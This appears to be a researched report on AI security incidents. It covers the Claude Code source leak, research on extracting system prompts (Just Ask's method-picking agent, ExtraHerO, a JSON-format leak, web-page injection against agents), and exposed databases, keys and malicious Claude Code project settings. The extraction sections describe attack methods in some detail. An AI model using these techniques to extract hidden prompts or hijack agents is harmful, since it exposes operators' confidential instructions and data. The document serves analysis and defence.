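Criminals began to exploit the publicity within a day. They created GitHub repositories that promised the leaked source or "unlocked enterprise features", and some appeared near the top of Google's results for searches about the leak. Trend Micro found that the downloads contained two malicious programs. Vidar steals browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and session tokens, while GhostSocks routes other people's internet traffic through the victim's computer.

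Trend Micro scanned for repositories that used related keywords and were created within seven days of the leak. It found 104 and confirmed that two of them distributed malware. These counts don't measure how many people downloaded the files, and a single well-placed repository can reach many victims.

Trend Micro traces the same campaign back to February 2026 and lists more than 25 brands that it impersonated, including trading tools and a voice changer. The leak gave this existing operation a more attractive name for its files. The harm to victims was real, but the attackers did not need anything from Claude Code's source, and any other news that sent people looking for an unofficial download could have served the same purpose.

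### Rewrites and a letter from Congress

Developers soon rewrote the code in other languages. wshoffner.dev credits Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, with rewriting the core of the program within hours, first in Python and then in Rust. The Decoder reports that one programmer used AI tools to do this kind of translation. heise online's *Claude Code Leak* names one such project, Claw-Code. According to HKU's *Claude’s code* (2026), a rewritten version became the fastest-downloaded repository in GitHub's history. (PiunikaWeb calls the popular rewrite OpenCode, probably by mistake for Claw-Code.)

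Some of these developers hoped that a rewrite would escape copyright claims. PiunikaWeb wrote that the rewrites look safe "at least on paper" because they are new implementations. That depends on how they were made, since a developer who writes a new program from a description of the original's behaviour is in a stronger position than one who has an AI tool translate the leaked files one by one. The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Decoder, reported that Anthropic had "copies and adaptations" removed, so the company's claims covered more than exact copies. The rewrites also made the leak harder to contain, because GitHub can easily find identical files, but somebody has to judge whether a program in another language copies the original.

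According to pete-builds, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the leak on 2 April. He warned that it could "erode the U.S. AI advantage" and asked how it had happened, how Anthropic had changed its internal safety protocols, and what foreign adversaries could learn from the architecture. The letter does not establish that a foreign government gained anything from the code.

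### Use in research

Researchers have used the leaked code to study how commercial agents work. Barbaste and colleagues relied on the circulated snapshot for the Claude Code part of their comparison, and Ong and Vikati drew their list of outside companies from the leaked files.

Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *SDAD*, rely on press reports instead. They cite the 512,000 lines as an example of how large a commercial coding agent can be. Some commentators took the background-agent features as a sign that Anthropic builds software mostly with AI, but Nguyen and Nguyen caution that press coverage and forum posts cannot measure how much of the code an AI wrote.

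The leaked code also becomes outdated. Barbaste and colleagues used July 2026 releases of the other systems, but their copy of Claude Code dates from the March leak. Any difference they found between Claude Code and a competitor could therefore reflect four months of development rather than a lasting difference in design. Anthropic could settle such questions by publishing the current source. Without it, outsiders have to test the product's behaviour or examine the compiled program.

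## How system prompts come out through a model's answers

An outsider extracting a system prompt has only the model's answers to work from, unlike someone who finds a source map. The model may recite its instructions exactly, paraphrase them, or make some up, and there is usually no file to check the result against. Models disclose their prompts often enough that nobody disputes the weakness, but it is much harder to establish how much of the real prompt a given extraction contains.

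### Why a model can repeat its instructions

A language model receives the system prompt and the user's message as one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each part came from. It computes every new word of its answer from the whole sequence, so it can copy from any part, including the system prompt. Users rely on this ability whenever they ask an assistant to quote a contract or correct a paragraph, so a company can't simply train it away.

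Companies train models to follow the operator's text over the user's when the two conflict, but this priority doesn't make either text unreadable. Operators who want to keep a prompt secret usually add an instruction not to reveal it. Like any other rule in a prompt, that instruction works only when the model follows it, so enforcing secrecy requires a check outside the prompt.

*Just Ask* attributes the failures to two known weaknesses of safety training. First, training also teaches models to be helpful, so a request that makes disclosure look like help can override the secrecy rule. Second, models learn when to refuse from familiar kinds of request, so they may answer the same request in an unusual form.

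The markers are also only as reliable as the server that writes them. Shinobi (2025), a security company's blog, describes an application whose server accepted the whole conversation history from the client without checking who had written each part. A user could therefore insert messages in another participant's name, which was enough to extract the system prompt.

### Inferring a rule from ordinary answers

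An outsider can also learn a rule that the model never recites. Operators write instructions to change the model's answers, so the answers contain evidence about the instructions.

Suppose an online bookshop runs an assistant, and a customer suspects that a hidden rule requires it either to avoid giving delivery times or to keep its answers short. Answers about placing an order omit the delivery time in 80 percent of cases under the avoidance rule and 20 percent under the brevity rule, so each omission is four times as likely under the avoidance rule. If the customer starts with even odds, three independent answers with this omission raise the odds of the avoidance rule to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of about 98.5 percent. If the customer initially thought the avoidance rule unlikely, at 1 to 16, the same answers would raise the odds to 4 to 1.

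This works only if the answers are independent. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so three replies in one conversation may be worth little more than one. The odds also cover only the explanations the customer has thought of. If the model learned during training to avoid promising delivery dates, it might leave them out 80 percent of the time even with no rule in the prompt. No number of answers could then distinguish the trained habit from the hidden rule, so the customer would have to compare the assistant with the same model running without the bookshop's prompt.

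Inferring rules from a model's answers reveals what a rule does but not its wording. It also misses rules that don't affect those answers, such as an instruction about refunds for damaged atlases when the questions are all about novels.

### Early extractions

Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro named the attack "prompt leaking" in a 2022 study of GPT-3. They distinguished it from goal hijacking, in which an attacker gets the model to do a different task from the one the operator set.

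The best-known early case came in February 2023, days after Microsoft introduced a chatbot in its Bing search engine. Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, got the chatbot to disclose its instructions, which included its internal name, Sydney, and a rule against revealing that name. Microsoft later confirmed to The Verge that the rules were genuine.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito made the first systematic measurements in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023). They ran simple text requests against eleven models whose prompts they knew, and often recovered the prompts. Because models can invent prompts, they also trained a classifier that compares several extractions from the same service and estimates whether one of them is correct. They could check how often matching extractions were accurate because they knew the true prompts.

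In 2024, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov presented output2prompt, a way to recover a prompt without asking for it. They trained a separate model on examples of prompts and the ordinary answers they produced, until it could write a likely prompt from the answers alone. Telling a model to keep its prompt secret offers little protection against this method, because none of the questions are suspicious.

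### Forty-one models in January 2026

*Just Ask* describes a coding agent that does the questioning by itself. The researchers designed its 28 methods by hand. Half use a single message and the other half take several turns. Some methods try to persuade the model, for example by claiming authority or offering something in return, while others change the form of the request, such as its language.

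The agent picks its next method with a standard formula, the upper confidence bound:

score = r + √2 × √(ln N / n)

Here r is the method's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, and N is the number of attempts with all methods. The second term is large for methods with few attempts, so the agent keeps trying them. Suppose that, after 12 attempts, one method has worked four times out of eight and another has failed in its only attempt. The first scores about 1.29 and the second about 2.23, so the agent tries the second again. The paper calls the agent "self-evolving", but it only learns which methods to choose, and the methods stay the same.

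The researchers tested 41 models through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, and allowed up to 20 attempts on each. Twelve were closed models, 23 were open models, whose weights are public, and six were fine-tunes, modified versions of existing models. The agent succeeded on its first attempt with 85 percent of them, so it had little to learn on most models. Closed models took 4.8 turns on average, compared with 2.4 for open models and 1.3 for fine-tunes. The results date from January 2026, and companies have since released newer models.

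The researchers did not know the true prompts of most of these models, so they measured how closely the extracted texts agreed with each other. Software converted each text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content. Texts with similar content have similar lists and a similarity score close to 1. The researchers scored pairs of extractions made by the same method and pairs made by different methods. The consistency score is the mean of the two results, and 0.7 or more counts as a success. For GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, agreement was 0.846 within a method and 0.809 across methods, for a consistency score of 0.828.

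By this measure the agent succeeded with all 41 models. But the researchers chose the threshold after looking at the scores, and the lowest score was 0.715. The success rate would have been 90.2 percent with a threshold of 0.75, 73.2 percent with 0.80, and 46.3 percent with 0.85.

Most of the extractions in *Just Ask* were weak by the paper's own grading, despite the "100 percent" figure. Of the 41 models, one (2 percent) yielded a verbatim extraction, 12 (29 percent) yielded strong semantic recoveries with detailed structure and specific rules, and 28 (68 percent) yielded weak ones with a basic identity and generic principles. The abstract's claim of "full or near-complete system prompt recovery" therefore fits 13 models at most. A summary for general readers on the website of ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the stronger claim, saying that the agent recovered the instructions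 "nearly every time".

### Can there be an extraction without a prompt?

OpenRouter gives developers access to models, and the developer normally supplies the system prompt, so a model reached this way may have no operator prompt. When asked about its instructions, it can still describe itself, because training has taught it a name, some principles and a list of things to refuse. It will probably give much the same description each time, whatever the extraction method, and would then get a high consistency score even though there was no operator prompt to extract.

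An example in the paper's appendix shows how easily this could happen. Two extractions from an unnamed "Model X" both say that it is an AI assistant from Company Y, that it follows principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and that it declines harmful requests. Almost any commercial assistant could have written either text, but the paper treats their similarity of 0.891 as a successful extraction.

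Eleven of the 41 models (26.8 percent) named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI, which supports the same conclusion. A company is unlikely to name a competitor as the developer in its own system prompt, and *Just Ask* attributes the errors to training on other models' outputs. Step3, a model by the Chinese company StepFun, named three different developers depending on the method, but still scored 0.770 and counted as a success.

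In some of the logs, the models also seem to have been composing their answers on the spot. Claude Opus 4.5 shared its principles but denied having a document it could quote. The researchers recorded this as a partial result, but with a bare interface the denial may have been true. After eleven turns, GPT-5.2-Codex produced a template that it presented as fictional but that, according to the paper, mirrors the real prompt's structure. The agent asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, about principles, refusals and priorities in turn, and the model answered each question. An "extracted" prompt assembled from these answers would have a clear structure even if the model had never seen a system prompt, because the structure came from the questions.

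However, a bare interface can still contain hidden text. According to Shinobi, OpenAI adds a hidden preamble to developers' requests, with safety guidelines, the current date and internal settings. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast returned exact policy text with its markup tags, which looks much more like copying than self-description. So the 41 results probably include real prompts, trained self-descriptions and mixtures of the two, which the consistency score can't distinguish.

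This also affects the paper's findings about what system prompts contain. The researchers analysed 46 texts, the 41 from these models and five from the agents in Claude Code, and found that 96 percent mention avoiding harm, 91 percent helpfulness and 89 percent honesty. They conclude that the industry has converged on these principles. These figures aren't good evidence of what companies write in their prompts, though the conclusion may be true of how they train their models.

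### Checks against known prompts

The researchers checked whether models were inventing the extracted prompts by comparing extractions with prompts they could obtain in other ways. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, and the extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the official text. For Claude Code's file-exploring subagent, they used a prompt that outsiders had taken from the client program, and the similarity was 0.94. These high scores show that the method can recover a real prompt when there is one.

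*System Prompt Open* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts extracted from Claude Code in January with the source code leaked in March 2026, and reported an accuracy of 85 to 95 percent. The most accurate extraction, for the file-exploring subagent, missed only one entry in a list of forbidden commands. The extraction for the planning subagent added details to the output format that were not in the source. The extraction for the main agent, at 85 percent, missed two sections and about 40 percent of the detailed rules on code style. Anthropic may have changed some of the text between January and March, but an extraction rated 85 percent accurate can still have large gaps.

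The length of the main agent's extracted prompt also suggests that it was incomplete. *Just Ask* says in its introduction that Claude Code disclosed its own instructions, "totaling 6,973 tokens". According to the appendix, that figure is the total for all five agents, and the main agent's prompt accounts for only 1,707 tokens. Anthropic's representative figure for Claude Code's system prompt is 4,200 tokens. The versions may differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

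The paper also compares extractions with the prompts of five production systems and reports an average similarity of 0.703. It does not give the source of the true prompts for the closed systems, which makes this number hard to assess. If they came from collections of earlier leaks, for example, the test would compare one extraction with another.

Another of the paper's checks is weaker. The paper reports that the extractions have the structure researchers would expect of production prompts, and that 91 percent contain explicit statements of priority. But its table of results for each model marks a priority hierarchy for only 12 of the 41. According to the table's caption, the researchers recorded agreement within a method for two models and across methods for 32, yet the rows give both scores for every model. These may be editing errors, but they make it difficult to tell which measurements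 the researchers took.

The researchers' most direct evidence for the consistency score comes from a controlled test. They gave known prompts to four models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast) and tracked the extraction turn by turn. The consistency score and the similarity to the true prompt rose together, with a correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). For GPT-5.2, consistency rose from 0.49 after two turns to 0.83 after ten, and similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.78.

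This supports using consistency to track progress when a model has a prompt. It doesn't cover the disputed case, where the model may have no prompt, because all four models had one. The paper reports only three measurements per model, and both scores could rise together simply because the texts get longer and more detailed during the conversation. A better control would run the same questions on a model with an empty system prompt. If its answers were about as consistent as the other models' answers, the score would not be evidence that a hidden prompt exists.

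The choice of test prompts adds to the problem. The researchers built them from their earlier extractions, so they contain an identity, principles such as helpfulness and honesty, and a list of refusals. A model that ignored the prompt and described itself from training would produce something quite similar. Prompts with details no model could guess, such as an invented product code or an odd rule about dates, would make a much stricter test.

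### Agents that show only their actions

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* that earlier attacks assumed short prompts and full answers, while modern prompts are long and structured and many agents show the user only their final actions. They wrote or collected 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from roughly 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and ran them on GPT-4o. A basic attack recovered less as the prompts became more complex. It also did worse when the service removed the model's reasoning and tool calls from the answer.

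The study makes a convincing case against similarity as a measure. In one example, the true prompt tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarize upcoming events. A text that tells the agent to refuse to do these things scores 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while an accurate paraphrase scores 27.

The researchers therefore added their own keyword measure. They had a model list the important terms in the true prompt, such as tool names, roles and constraints, and counted how many appeared in the extraction. Their attack, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of a typical agent prompt and fills in one part at a time. A second model compares each answer with the template and decides what to ask about next. Across the 150 chatbot prompts, ExtraHerO recovered an average of 30.89 percent of the keywords, compared with 19.96 percent for the best earlier method. The output2prompt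 method, which infers the prompt from ordinary answers, recovered only 0.34 percent, though Li and colleagues gave it just four questions per prompt.

They also attacked six agents that operate phones, browsers or desktop computers. These agents don't chat with the attacker, so the questions appeared as visible text on a malicious web page, and the agents typed their replies into a field on that page.

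| Agent | Platform | Similarity to the true prompt (out of 100) | Keywords recovered (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent | Phone | 82.49 | 76.92 |
| AppAgent | Phone | 82.50 | 33.33 |
| BrowserUse | Web | 86.19 | 26.67 |
| SeeAct | Web | 77.98 | 4.00 |
| Agent-S | Desktop | 86.80 | 34.62 |
| UFO | Desktop | 79.32 | 17.07 |

The similarity scores are all within nine points of each other, while keyword recovery ranges from 4 to 77 percent. Earlier methods produced texts for these agents that had none of the keywords but still scored up to 74 for similarity. *Just Ask* used different software to compute similarity, so its scores aren't directly comparable. Still, a similarity of 0.7 between two descriptions of AI assistants may mean very little.

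Scoring an extraction by counting keywords doesn't penalize invented instructions. One of the test prompts was for a warehouse assistant with three functions and a rule about stock levels below ten units. ExtraHerO recovered all three functions, the rule and the output format, and scored 100 percent. But its text also told the assistant to consider seasonality, supplier reliability and regulatory compliance, none of which are in the true prompt. An outsider with only the extraction could not tell which parts were real.

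Li and colleagues also tested whether an extracted prompt helps a later attack that tries to make the chatbot obey a planted instruction. The attack succeeded in 13.33 percent of cases without an extracted prompt and in 76.67 percent with ExtraHerO's. It also succeeded in 40.67 percent of cases with output2prompt's text, even though that text contained almost none of the true keywords. The researchers worded the attack differently when they included an extraction, so much of the increase may come from the wording rather than knowledge of the prompt.

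### Telling the model to keep its prompt secret

*Just Ask* tested instructions against disclosure on its four models with known prompts. One version of the prompt had no such instruction, another had a single sentence asking the model not to share its configuration, and an "attack-aware" version had about 2,500 characters describing the known methods, with instructions for responding to them. The numbers measure how similar the extracted prompt is to the true one, so a lower number means better protection.

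| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Attack-aware instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction reduced similarity by 6.0 percent on average, though similarity rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5. The attack-aware instruction reduced it by 18.4 percent. The paper calls this the practical upper bound for protection by instructions alone, but the researchers tested only one attack-aware instruction, and a different one might work better.

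These percentages probably understate the protection. If two unrelated assistant prompts have a similarity of, say, 0.5, then a fall from 0.719 to 0.587 removes more than half of the attacker's gain above that level. Checking this would require measuring how similar an uninformed guess is to the real prompt, which the paper's figures don't show.

Li and colleagues provide some evidence that the choice of measure matters. They too added a plain secrecy instruction, which reduced the similarity of ExtraHerO's extractions by about 11 percent, from 81.41 to 72.64, but reduced keyword recovery by 71 percent, from 49.90 to 14.60 percent. The model still produced text that looked like its prompt, but without most of the specific content. The starting keyword figure is higher than the 30.89 percent for all 150 prompts, so this test probably used a different selection. The result comes from one older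 model, and the researchers had not designed their attack to get around defences.

The instruction made little difference to output2prompt, whose keyword recovery went from 1.11 to 1.79 percent. This makes sense because the method doesn't involve asking for the prompt, but recovery was so low in both cases that the comparison is weak evidence.

An operator still can't rely on such an instruction to protect secrets. Attackers can keep trying and need to succeed only once, and 14.60 percent of the keywords could include the one that matters.

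### When the prompt holds and the rest comes out

A secrecy instruction can also work as intended and still leave most of the hidden context exposed. *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes how the security company Quarkslab tested a customer's support assistant before its release. The testers made more than 200 attempts. The first 129 asked the assistant about itself in various ways, and all failed. The testers then specified the format of the answer instead of asking for information. The first such attempt also failed, but the next one, number 131, produced a leak.

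When the assistant answered in JSON instead of prose, it included internal data that it normally left out. The testers obtained the names of the assistant's components, its tool calls with their arguments, the output of its safety classifier, and retrieved documents with their metadata. Some of these documents were internal procedures for support staff. The testers never obtained the system prompt.

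El Yadini explains that a guardrail in the system prompt "reads the question, not the answer." The assistant had instructions to refuse questions about itself, but a request for a certain format isn't one. The internal data was already in the context window because the model needed it to write its normal replies. He argues that operators have to filter the output, since no list of forbidden questions will cover every way of asking.

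To preserve confidentiality, he demonstrates the attack on a copy that he built for a fictional health insurer, with GPT-4.1 mini as the model. The copy is simpler than the real assistant, and he says it shows how the attack works but not how often it succeeds. Its advantage over most extraction studies is that he knows what the tools returned, and in his main example the JSON answer is the tool's actual output. Where the tool output is unknown, readers should be careful, because a model can make up a convincing JSON record as easily as a convincing sentence.

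Restricting a model's chat replies doesn't necessarily keep its system prompt secret. The security company Praetorian describes an assistant for administrative tasks that could reply only with fixed templates, so it couldn't write out its prompt in the conversation. But the model also filled in form fields, and the testers extracted the system prompt through those.

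## Exposed databases, keys and configuration files

If a company leaves its files on an open server, outsiders can read them without questioning a model. Most of these exposures come from mistakes that are older than AI products, such as a forgotten setting, a database without a password or a key in a public file. Coding agents add a newer problem because they apply settings files that come with other people's projects.

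### Storage that is public by default

Anthropic runs its website on a content management system, which staff use to prepare pages, images and documents for publication. In March 2026, files in this system were accessible without a login, including files Anthropic had never published. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, reports that anyone with technical knowledge could query the system for its files and retrieve them. Every upload was public unless someone changed a setting to make it private.

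When uploads are public by default, a forgotten privacy setting is hard to notice. The finished page looks right either way, so the author gets no sign that strangers can also read the drafts. If uploads were private by default, an author who forgot to change the setting would see a picture missing from the finished page.

Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge who reviewed the material for Fortune, counted close to 3,000 unpublished files. Many were unused banners and logos, so the leak was smaller than the count suggests. A few were more sensitive, including an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave and a PDF describing an invitation-only retreat for European chief executives.

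The most newsworthy file was a draft blog post about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not yet announced. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the draft had headings and a publication date, so it was probably part of a planned launch. According to the draft, Anthropic had finished training the model, which was expensive to run and scored much higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. The draft also called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and described a plan to give organizations early access so they could strengthen their software against attacks.

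Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a new model with early customers and called it the most capable it had built. This makes the draft much better evidence of the company's plans than the disabled features in Claude Code's source, which leaked five days later (Ng, 2026, *How Basic Oversights Exposed Anthropic's Secrets*). The draft's comparison with other companies' models is weaker evidence because it comes from Anthropic's own unfinished announcement and the published passages include no scores.

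Anthropic closed the store on 26 March, the day Fortune told the company about it. Anthropic blamed "human error in the CMS configuration" and said that the files did not involve customer data, its core infrastructure or its AI systems. Pauwels and Roy Paz, who had found the material separately, gave descriptions consistent with this. Nolan does not report how long the store had been open or who else had read it. She also mentions a similar case from 2018, when a public file on Apple's website revealed the names of new iPhones hours before their launch.

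### A database without a password

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, made a simpler mistake that was worse for its users. In January 2025, soon after its R1 model attracted worldwide attention, one of its databases was reachable over the internet without a password. Wiz, a cloud-security company, found the database within minutes of starting to examine DeepSeek's public systems. Wiz published its findings on 29 January, and Fortune (2025) covered them two days later.

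The database contained logs, which programmers keep to work out why a service failed. One table had more than a million entries, the oldest from 6 January. The entries included users' chats in plain text, API keys, folder structures and references to internal services. Logs easily end up with this mixture because complete records of requests are the most useful for debugging, and a complete request can include both the user's words and the credential sent with them.

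The table recorded the activity of DeepSeek's services as well as chats, so the million log entries do not represent a million conversations. Wiz does not estimate how many users the exposure affected. The date of the oldest entry does not show how long the database had been open, because DeepSeek could have deleted earlier records or opened the server after that date.

Visitors could also run any command on the database, so they could have changed or deleted records as well as read them. Depending on the server's settings, they might have been able to read passwords and other files stored on it. Wiz says it ran no intrusive queries beyond listing what was there, so it did not test this deeper access.

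DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it. That protected later conversations, but Wiz does not say whether the company replaced the exposed keys. Wiz does not list system prompts or model weights among the database's contents. DeepSeek had already published R1's weights, so the users' conversations were far more sensitive than the model.

### The xAI keys

Keys can also leak outside a company's servers, for example when a programmer writes a key into a file and uploads the folder containing it to a public GitHub repository.

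An employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, exposed a key in early 2025, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025). The key gave anyone who found it the employee's access to xAI's model service. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for credentials, found that it worked for at least 60 private or fine-tuned models. Some of the model names were themselves informative, including `tweet-rejector`, `grok-spacex-2024-11-04` and `grok-2.5V`, which xAI had not released.

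GitGuardian's Eric Fourrier said that xAI seemed to have fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and Tesla. If so, someone with the key might have been able to extract company information by questioning them, but KrebsOnSecurity does not report that anyone tested this. Philippe Caturegli, the security consultant who publicized the leak, saw no indication that the key gave access to user or federal government data.

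GitGuardian's marketing chief, Carole Winqwist, went further and said an attacker could use such access to "tweak" the model. The reported facts don't support that, because the key let its holder query the models, and queries don't change a model's weights.

GitGuardian had sent the employee an automatic warning on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, so the warning had apparently not reached anyone who would revoke the key. That day, GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, which told it to report the leak through xAI's bug bounty program (which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws). The repository disappeared from GitHub a few hours later. xAI did not comment.

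KrebsOnSecurity's *Tag Archives* for xAI include a second leak, from July 2025. Marko Elez, an employee of the US Department of Government Efficiency, published a key that gave access to more than four dozen xAI models. Because he worked for the government, checks limited to xAI's own repositories would probably have missed the key.

### How often AI companies leak keys

To measure how common such leaks are, Wiz researchers searched GitHub for credentials belonging to the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies. According to Wiz's *Exposure Report*, 65 percent of the companies had leaked credentials that the researchers could verify. SecureWorld's *Two-Thirds of Leading AI Companies Leaking Secrets on GitHub, Report Finds* (2025) names the researchers as Shay Berkovich and Rami McCarthy.

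The researchers searched more thoroughly than an ordinary scan would, checking old versions of files, deleted forks, the logs of automated builds, and gists (short files that users share on GitHub). A key deleted from the current version of a file remains in the repository's history. They also searched the personal public repositories of employees and contributors, and looked for types of AI-service keys that common scanners often miss.

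Wiz left out "the few" of the 50 companies that had no presence on GitHub and doesn't say how many remained, so the figure represents roughly 30 companies. A company counts as affected whether it leaked one minor key or dozens of important ones, and whether the keys were in its main repository or an employee's side project.

Wiz had no comparison group of other software companies, so the survey doesn't show that AI companies are more careless than others. The sample also excludes large public companies such as Google and Microsoft. Wiz's results contradict its initial hypothesis that any AI company with a big enough presence on GitHub "DEFINITELY has exposed secrets". Wiz found no leak at one company with 60 public repositories, but it did find one at a company with no public repositories and only 14 members on GitHub.

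The possible harm is clearer from the individual cases than from the percentage. LangChain, which makes tools for building AI applications, leaked keys with permission to manage its account on its own monitoring platform. ElevenLabs, a voice-generation company, leaked a key in a settings file for connecting an AI assistant to outside tools. Wiz says both companies fixed the problem promptly.

An unnamed company leaked a token that gave access to about 1,000 private models on Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share model files. This could be much more serious than the xAI leaks, because a Hugging Face token that can read a private model normally lets its holder download the weights, while xAI's keys let people query models that stayed on its servers. Wiz does not say whether anyone downloaded them. Other keys belonging to the company's employees exposed the training data of many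 private models.

Almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies either failed to arrive or got no reply. The xAI employee's case therefore doesn't look unusual, and a leaked key can stay usable long after somebody has noticed it. Wiz sells security products and benefits from alarming results, but the companies it names could easily have disputed its claims.

### Settings supplied by a stranger

A configuration file can do harm without containing any secrets. Developers often download projects written by strangers, and a project's shared Claude Code settings come with the code. *Caught in the Hook* (2026), by Donenfeld and Vanunu of the security company Check Point, describes three flaws that let a malicious project run commands on a developer's computer or steal the developer's API key.

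When a user opens an unfamiliar folder, Claude Code shows a dialog asking whether they trust it. One flaw involved hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, for example to tidy the code after each edit. According to the dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so users could reasonably expect another prompt before anything ran. But if the folder contained a stranger's hook, it ran as soon as they accepted.

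Another flaw involved the outside tool servers that a project can ask Claude Code to start. Anthropic had added a clearer warning about these servers, but the project's own settings could approve them in advance, so the commands ran before the user had answered the trust question. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-59536 in CVE, a public catalogue of known software flaws.

The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed users' API keys. A project's settings could change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, and the program began sending them before the user had answered. Each request included the user's key, so an attacker who controlled the new address received it. The early requests also seemed to contain file names and descriptions of recent code changes.

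| What a stranger's settings could do | Reported to Anthropic | Fixed | Catalogue entry | Severity (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run commands once the user had accepted an unclear warning | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 | GitHub advisory, no CVE listed | Not given |
| Run commands before the user answered | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 | CVE-2025-59536 | 8.7, high |
| Redirect requests and the API key before the user answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 | CVE-2026-21852 | 5.3, medium, or 7.5, high |

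The scores use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for software flaws. *CVE-2025-59536 Detail* (2025), in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists GitHub's score of 8.7. *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, adds a score of 8.8 under an older version of the scale, so there is little disagreement about this flaw's severity.

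The scores for CVE-2026-21852 differ more. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* (2026) gives GitHub's score of 5.3, while the record at GCVE (2026), another vulnerability catalogue, also includes NVD's own later score of 7.5. The two organizations used different versions of the scale, and GitHub rated the loss of confidential information low, while NVD rated it high. Check Point calls both flaws "critical", a label used only for scores of at least 9 on the scale.

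An experiment by Donenfeld and Vanunu supports the higher of the two scores. Anthropic lets teams store files in a shared workspace, and the researchers set up a workspace with two keys. They found that someone with either key could read and delete every file in it and add new ones, and they got around a rule that was supposed to prevent downloads. A thief who stole one developer's key could therefore steal or delete the whole team's files, as well as run up that developer's bill.

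Anthropic fixed the hooks problem with a more explicit warning. Claude Code also now starts tool servers and makes network requests only after the user agrees to trust the project. Version 1.0.111 fixes CVE-2025-59536 and version 2.0.65 fixes CVE-2026-21852, and users with automatic updates received both. These changes give users a real choice, but a malicious project can still harm someone who accepts it.

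These records show no sign that criminals used the key-stealing flaw. The GCVE entry includes a US government assessment that lists exploitation as "none", but the assessment dates from the day the flaw became public, so it can't cover later attacks. A statistical forecast from May 2026 in the same entry put the probability of exploitation at 0.034 percent.

### Why write access is worse than read access

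The Claude Code flaws depended on a stranger being able to write a file that the product would later apply. A similar attack is possible on a company's own servers if the company stores its system prompt in a database. Companies do this so that staff can reword an instruction and have the product use the new text from the next request, without a software release.

Anyone else who can write to the database can do the same. They can then not only read the product's instructions but also change them for every user. An assistant for financial analysts could, for example, start to favour one supplier or leave out a class of risks, and its answers would still look normal. After such an exposure, the company has to compare every stored prompt with a trusted copy, and it may also have to review the answers users received in the meantime.

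The harm outsiders can do with write access to an exposed database depends on what it contains. They could have altered DeepSeek's logs, but a chatbot doesn't normally take its instructions from logs, so this would have damaged the records without changing the chatbot's answers. Even if outsiders could rewrite a system prompt, the permission checks in the harness would still work.

### Lilli

The best-known report of writable prompts concerns Lilli, an internal AI platform that McKinsey launched in 2023. The consulting firm's staff use it to search company research, analyse documents and prepare client work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, published on 9 March 2026, claims that an automated agent gained full read and write access to Lilli's production database within two hours, without a password.

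According to CodeWall, 22 of more than 200 service addresses did not require a login. One of them had an SQL injection flaw, so text sent by a user could become part of a database command. This type of flaw is decades old and has nothing to do with language models. But Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, so an outsider could have used the flaw to rewrite the assistant's instructions.

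Two days later, McKinsey (2026) confirmed part of the story. It said that a security researcher had alerted it to a vulnerability in Lilli, that it had fixed the problem within hours, and that an outside forensics firm had helped it investigate.

| Subject | What CodeWall claims | What McKinsey says |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw | SQL injection without a login, found on 28 February | Confirms a vulnerability, without details |
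| The repair | Complete on 2 March | Fixed within hours |
| Chats | 46.5 million messages readable in plain text | No evidence that anyone accessed client data |
| Files | 728,000, with sensitive names and download addresses | No evidence that anyone accessed client data |
| System prompts | Readable and writable | Not mentioned |
| Altered prompts | Possible, but no claim that it happened | Not mentioned |

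The two accounts could both be true. CodeWall says it limited its access to the minimum needed to confirm the flaws and their scope, so it could have counted the messages and seen some employee identifiers without opening any client's information. McKinsey says it found no evidence of access to client data, but the data could still have been accessible.

The accounts disagree more directly about the files. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, a person close to McKinsey said the files were stored separately and "never at risk", although CodeWall had described a direct download address for anyone who knew where to look. CodeWall has not published evidence that it could open them. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* nevertheless reports that the agent gained access to 728,000 confidential files.

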